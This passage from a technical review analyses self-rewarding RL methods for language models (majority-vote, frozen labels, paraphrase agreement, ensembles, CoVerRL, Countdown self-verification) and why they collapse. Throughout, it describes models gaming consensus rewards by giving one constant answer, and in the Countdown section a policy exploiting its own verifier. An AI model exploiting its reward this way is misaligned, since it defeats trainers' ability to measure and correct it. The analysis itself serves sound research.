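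A trainer could keep the consensus reward and add a small term that rewards $H(A)$. The consensus reward scores one constant answer for all prompts the same as a separate fixed answer for each, and even a small term would favor the latter. To avoid penalizing answers that are common for good reason, the trainer could apply the term only to answers whose pooled share has risen far above their share in the untrained model's rollouts. The trainer would have to pool answers over many batches, because 16 or 32 prompts are too few to estimate these shares. The term would directly discourage collapse to a single answer, but it would not correct wrong majorities.

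Nobody seems to have trained a language model this way, though some researchers have used mutual information between other quantities. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (2024) describes a method that strengthens the link between a model's responses and a set of written principles for a given query. A model could satisfy that objective even if its responses didn't depend on the query.

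*UpSkill* (2026) uses a mutual-information reward to teach a model a set of distinct ways of responding. One experiment on GSM8K used only this reward, without correctness labels or a KL penalty. Pass@k rose, but training often collapsed within 2,000 steps. The reported scores come from checkpoints saved before collapse, at step 200 for Llama and step 800 for Qwen. *UpSkill* attributes the collapse to the high learning rate and the missing KL penalty.

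## Can frozen labels, early stopping or outside checks prevent collapse?

A frozen label or an outside check removes the incentive to give every question the same answer, because training can't change what earns the reward. Early stopping only saves a checkpoint from before the collapse. Other methods check answers using the same model or models trained alongside it. These methods make collapse harder to reach, but giving every question the same answer can still earn full reward.

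### Early stopping and easier problems

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies for the collapse of SRT on DAPO. The simplest was to hold out 1% of the dataset, about 170 problems with known answers, and stop training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so this small labelled set was enough to find a good checkpoint for all of them.

The best SRT checkpoint still fell well short of the ground-truth run. Coverage may already have fallen by that checkpoint, so a trainer who cares about coverage should also measure pass@16 on the held-out problems. Shafayat and colleagues did not test the baseline of training directly on the 170 labelled problems. Jin and colleagues needed only 616 problems to match training on 17,000 with an answer key, so a small labelled set may be more useful as training data than as a stopping rule.

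Without any labels, a trainer could watch for the sudden rise in majority reward and KL divergence. In the DAPO run this came just as accuracy began to fall, so the trainer would have to return to an earlier checkpoint. (The Model Collapse Step of He and colleagues comes far too late for this purpose, because reward accuracy is already below 1% by then.)

Shafayat and colleagues also tried training on only the easiest third of DAPO. They selected these problems either by the starting model's accuracy, which requires an answer key, or by its majority share, which doesn't. With both selections, SRT stayed stable for three passes and performed about as well as ground-truth training on the whole dataset. The majority reward quickly approached 1 and settled around 0.9. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the model had too little learning signal left to exploit the reward. The same subsets also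 kept Qwen3-14B-Base stable, although they were selected using Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Selecting problems by majority share changes the training problems but not the reward, so a collapsed model still earns the full reward. Shafayat and colleagues write that collapse could still happen with longer training. The selection also keeps any problem on which the starting model is confidently wrong.

### Labels from the starting model

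The remaining SRT remedy changes the reward to use fixed labels. Shafayat and colleagues sampled solutions from the untrained model, stored the majority answer to each problem, and rewarded the model for matching those answers. Training was much more stable than with SRT, and accuracy was comparable. They conclude that updating the labels during training may bring little benefit and add to the instability. This counts against Zuo and colleagues' view that having labels improve with the model is a strength of the method.

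If $\hat a_0(x)$ is the stored answer to question $x$, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \mathbf 1[\mathrm{ans}(y) = \hat a_0(x)].$$

With frozen labels, the reward depends on the question and the response but no longer on the policy. If 3% of the stored answers are 1, a model that answers 1 to everything gets an average reward of 0.03, compared with 1 under SRT. To earn full reward, the model must reproduce the stored answers, so its marginal answer entropy will equal theirs. Any drift towards a constant answer also lowers the reward, which is visible in the training log.

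Like an answer key, a frozen label can also pull a drifting model back, whereas a majority vote can switch to the new favourite.

Training also rewards the stored answer when it is wrong. If the model later learns to solve the problem, the reward penalizes its correct answers. Because the vote happens only once, a trainer can use a very large number of samples, but more samples can't correct the label when the model's most likely answer is wrong. Answer entropy on each prompt still goes to zero at the optimum, so frozen labels don't protect coverage either.

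Wrong labels probably do more harm the more passes the model makes over the data. In a single pass, it sees each problem once and can hardly memorize the label. It can only learn habits that raise agreement with the labels across many problems. Sound reasoning is probably one of them, because wrong majority answers have many unrelated causes. Over many passes, the model can memorize the wrong answers individually.

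### What the fixed-reward test froze

He and colleagues also froze the labels when they made 1,024 updates from one set of majority votes, and accuracy fell to zero on all three validation tests. So frozen labels alone don't make heavy optimization safe, though this is a poor test of them because the rollouts were frozen too.

A frozen label corrects a model only if the trainer applies it to what the model currently writes. If the model starts answering 1 to every question, fresh rollouts will mostly get no reward, because 1 rarely matches the frozen label. Stored rollouts were written before this change, so their rewards don't reflect it. Training on them keeps raising the probability of old solutions that reached the majority answer and lowering that of old solutions that reached other answers, but it doesn't control what else the model writes.

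The fixed-reward test also updated the model separately for each prompt, which caused collapse within 20 steps in ordinary majority-vote training. If each of those steps covered a batch of 64 prompts, the 20 steps included 1,280 updates, close to the test's 1,024. The number of updates on stale data alone could therefore explain the failure. Shafayat and colleagues sampled new rollouts throughout, which may be why their frozen labels worked.

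He and colleagues take the majority reward of 1.0 at the end of the test as proof that the policy reached the optimum for the stored labels. But their own definition of this metric compares rollouts with the *current* majority, so a value of 1.0 means only that the model agreed with itself. It seems unlikely that the model learned 1,024 stored answers from one update per prompt while failing every validation problem. If it gave the same answer to every problem, it would get a majority reward of 1.0, and it would also fail every validation problem as long as that answer was never correct. Counting how many final answers matched the stored labels would show whether the model had learned them.

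### Agreement across wordings

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the model each problem in its original wording and as a paraphrase. The majority answer to each version becomes the label for rollouts on the other. He and colleagues list the method under its earlier name, Co-Reward, and describe the reward as the sum of agreement with each version's majority answer, but the formula in *Co-rewarding* uses only the majority answer from the other version.

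Suppose 60% of the rollouts on the original question give 12 and 40% give 7, while on the rephrased one 45% give 12 and 55% give 7. Training then pushes the original towards 7 and the rephrased version towards 12. Since the same weights answer both, the two pushes largely cancel. The answer shares for the two versions move closer together until one majority switches. The rephrased version is closer to switching, so both will probably settle on 12, which has the larger combined share. An answer that depends on the wording therefore gets less support than it would from a plain vote.

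Rephrasing a problem doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake on both versions. A model that misunderstands a theorem will misapply it in either version, and a model that always answers 1 earns full reward on both. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels still come from the current policy and may depend on the quality of the rephrasing.

Their second variant uses a slowly changing teacher, whose majority vote provides the label. After each step, the new teacher is a mixture of the old teacher, with weight $\alpha$, and the current policy, with weight $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0$ this is essentially an ordinary consensus reward, and with $\alpha = 1$ the teacher is frozen. At $\alpha = 0.99$, the teacher averages over roughly the last 100 steps. If the policy suddenly answers 1 everywhere, the teacher's majority vote stays with the old answers for a while, so the shortcut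 isn't rewarded. A slow drift can still be rewarded, because the teacher drifts with the policy. The printed schedule raises $\alpha$ to 1 by the end of training, so the teacher gradually freezes.

These are single-try accuracies, in percent, for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on MATH:

| Source of the label | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
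| Majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Rephrased question | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Slow teacher | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |
| Both combined | 81.4 | 91.0 | 54.1 | 13.3 |
| Known answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |

Rephrasing and the slow teacher each average 60.3% over the four tests, the same as training with known answers, while majority voting averages 58.6%. Combining rephrasing with the slow teacher gives 59.9%, no better than either alone. More than half of rephrasing's lead over majority voting comes from GSM8K. The untrained model did far worse on those grade-school problems than on the harder MATH500, which suggests that it often failed to present a readable answer. Part of the gain may therefore come from presenting answers readably.

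The majority-vote model had not collapsed in this comparison, so the table is evidence about accuracy, not stability. But Zhang and colleagues also report validation curves on which other self-rewarding methods collapsed and theirs didn't. This is consistent with the mechanism of a delayed or crossed label, but it doesn't rule out a later collapse.

### Votes from several models

An ensemble takes its votes from different models. He and colleagues give the formula for one such method, RLCCF, in which each of $N$ models answers a question $K$ times. If $c_n(a)$ is the number of times model $n$ gives answer $a$, the label is

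$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big(\max_{a'} c_n(a')\Big)\, c_n(a).$$

Each model's votes count in proportion to the size of its largest group, so a more self-consistent model has more influence. This is risky if one model has collapsed. Suppose three models answer eight times each. Two each answer 12 five times, with their other answers scattered, and the third answers 1 all eight times. A plain count favours 12 by ten votes to eight. With the weights, 12 gets $5\times5+5\times5=50$ and 1 gets $8\times8=64$, so the collapsed model determines the label for all three.

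Even a plain vote helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. On questions with two possible answers, three models that are each wrong 30% of the time produce a wrong majority 21.6% of the time if their errors are independent, and 30% of the time if they always err together. Models with similar pretraining data will share some errors from the start, and training them all on the joint label then reduces the differences that made the vote informative. A separate model that never trains on the joint label would stay different, though it might still make some of the same errors as the others.

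### One model that solves and checks

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, add a check of the reasoning to the vote. A single model alternates between solving problems and verifying solutions:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, and the majority answer becomes the provisional label.
2. The same model checks up to eight of the majority solutions. If half or more of the checks are negative, the trainer drops the problem.
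3. For the problems that remain, the model also checks a solution with the rarest answer, as many times as it checked majority solutions. The verifier earns reward for accepting the majority answer and for rejecting the rare one.
4. After each negative verdict, the model writes six revised solutions, which earn reward if they match the majority answer.

The verifier can block a wrong majority, which a vote alone can't do, but its training labels come from the same vote. When a wrong majority passes the check, the verifier learns to accept the mistake, and if the rare answer is correct, it learns to reject that answer. If every solution ends in 1 and the verifier accepts them all, there is no rare answer to learn from and both roles earn full reward, so the collapsed state is still an optimum.

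With Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH, CoVerRL's label accuracy rose from 75% to 88%, and its reward accuracy stayed above 90%. TTRL's labels stayed about 70% correct, and its reward accuracy fell from nearly 95% to about 80%. Some of CoVerRL's rise in label accuracy comes from dropping problems. By the end, its verifier filtered out nearly 50% of incorrect samples, up from 22%, and about 5% of correct ones. If these rates apply to whole problems, filtering votes that are 70% correct would give labels that are about 82% correct, and the remaining six points would have to come from better votes.

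The verifier still missed about half of the errors. Pan and colleagues also report that it caught around 40% of what they call confident errors, those with a majority share above 0.2. That share can mean as few as seven rollouts out of 32, so this result doesn't show what happens when 90% of the rollouts agree on a wrong answer.

CoVerRL's headline gains of 4.7 to 5.9 points over TTRL were measured after the model could check its answer and try again. On the first attempt, the average gains over four tests were 3.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 3.2 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 2.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. CoVerRL also used a wider clipping limit than the TTRL baseline, so the check may not account for all of these gains. An ablation on the smallest model is more informative and shows that training the verifier mattered. First-attempt accuracy averaged 36.9% with the full method, 34.6% without the filter,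 33.4% with an untrained verifier and 33.1% under TTRL.

But the verifier's accuracy needs a baseline, because a verifier can usually be right by accepting every answer on an easy test or rejecting every answer on a hard one. The last column below shows the accuracy of whichever strategy does better, assuming that the verifier judged the model's own first attempts.

| Model after CoVerRL | Test | Verifier accuracy | Best constant verdict |
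|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | MATH500 | 81.2% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH500 | 77.2% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 86.5% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | AIME 2024 | 48.9% | 90.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 75.6% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 | 58.8% | 85.4% |

The verifiers are useful on MATH500, but on AIME they accept so many wrong solutions that rejecting everything would be more accurate. They are weakest on the problems where a majority is most likely to be wrong. All three also improved on a RewardBench test of mathematical reasoning, which is good evidence that they learned more than patterns specific to their own model. The Llama model rose from 58.6 to 70.0, above GPT-4 Turbo's 67.3.

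The verifier can collapse as well. When Pan and colleagues combined majority labels with an existing verify-and-revise method, the verifier came to reject nearly every solution, and accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to nearly zero. They attribute this to unbalanced examples of correct and incorrect solutions. CoVerRL balances them, but it also uses a different training algorithm, so comparing the two methods doesn't show whether the imbalance caused the collapse. In another run, without extended reasoning, the verifier's responses shrank from over 500 tokens to just a verdict within 100 steps, and its accuracy suffered.

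CoVerRL trained for two passes over MATH, but SRT collapsed only after more than two passes over its 12,000 MATH problems. CoVerRL's results therefore show that the labels degrade more slowly, not that the method prevents eventual collapse.

### What computed the reward in Countdown?

In the Countdown game, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 6 and 25 can make 94 as $25\times4-6$. Finding a solution requires search, but a proposed one can be checked with arithmetic alone. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 such problems and present the results as a case study of external rewards, which don't come from the model's internal state.

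He and colleagues do not make clear where the reward came from. They write that the model judged its own solutions, but also that a scoring program was used "for reward score computation". The training reward was probably the model's own verdict. They trained a separate "oracle" run on the ground-truth reward, and the two runs would have been the same if the program had supplied both rewards. They also report that reward accuracy dropped around step 200, as the policy tried to exploit the verifier, whereas a reward from the program would have stayed accurate. The program was most likely used for measurement and for the oracle run.

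So we can learn little about outside evidence from this experiment. It does show that a model's own verdict can be a better reward than its average log-probability when the check is easy. Both models reached higher validation accuracy with self-verification, and the true reward kept rising after the drop at step 200. He and colleagues report no majority-vote run for comparison.

Unlike a vote, the verdict comes from a prompt that states the numbers, the target and the rules, so a constant answer should fail on nearly every problem if the model applies the rules. For the 1.7B base model, this depended on the prompt. It learned with a strict, step-by-step prompt but not with a shorter one. The instruction-tuned version learned with both and went from above 60% to over 80%.

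Reward accuracy after the recovery was only "above 0.5". A verifier that accepts every solution has a reward accuracy equal to the share of solutions that are correct. The 1.7B base model's final validation accuracy was below that of the untrained instruction-tuned model, which was just over 60%, so a reward accuracy above 0.5 doesn't by itself rule out a very lenient verifier for the base model. Training the solver can also change the verdicts, because the solver and the verifier share weights.

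A program that evaluates the expression doesn't have this weakness. He et al. list other checks, such as running code against tests, checking a formal proof in Lean, or testing a proposed integral numerically. Training can also use unlabelled text, rewarding the model for correctly predicting the next token of a document it can't alter. With any of these methods, the model gets little reward for a stock answer, however often it repeats it.

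Such checks can still miss errors, as weak unit tests do, and Yue and colleagues found that coverage can shrink even with correct rewards. A bigger problem is that many tasks have no easy check. The final answer to a competition problem is usually a number, and often the only way to verify it is to solve the problem again. Much of DAPO, the dataset on which SRT collapsed, consists of such problems.
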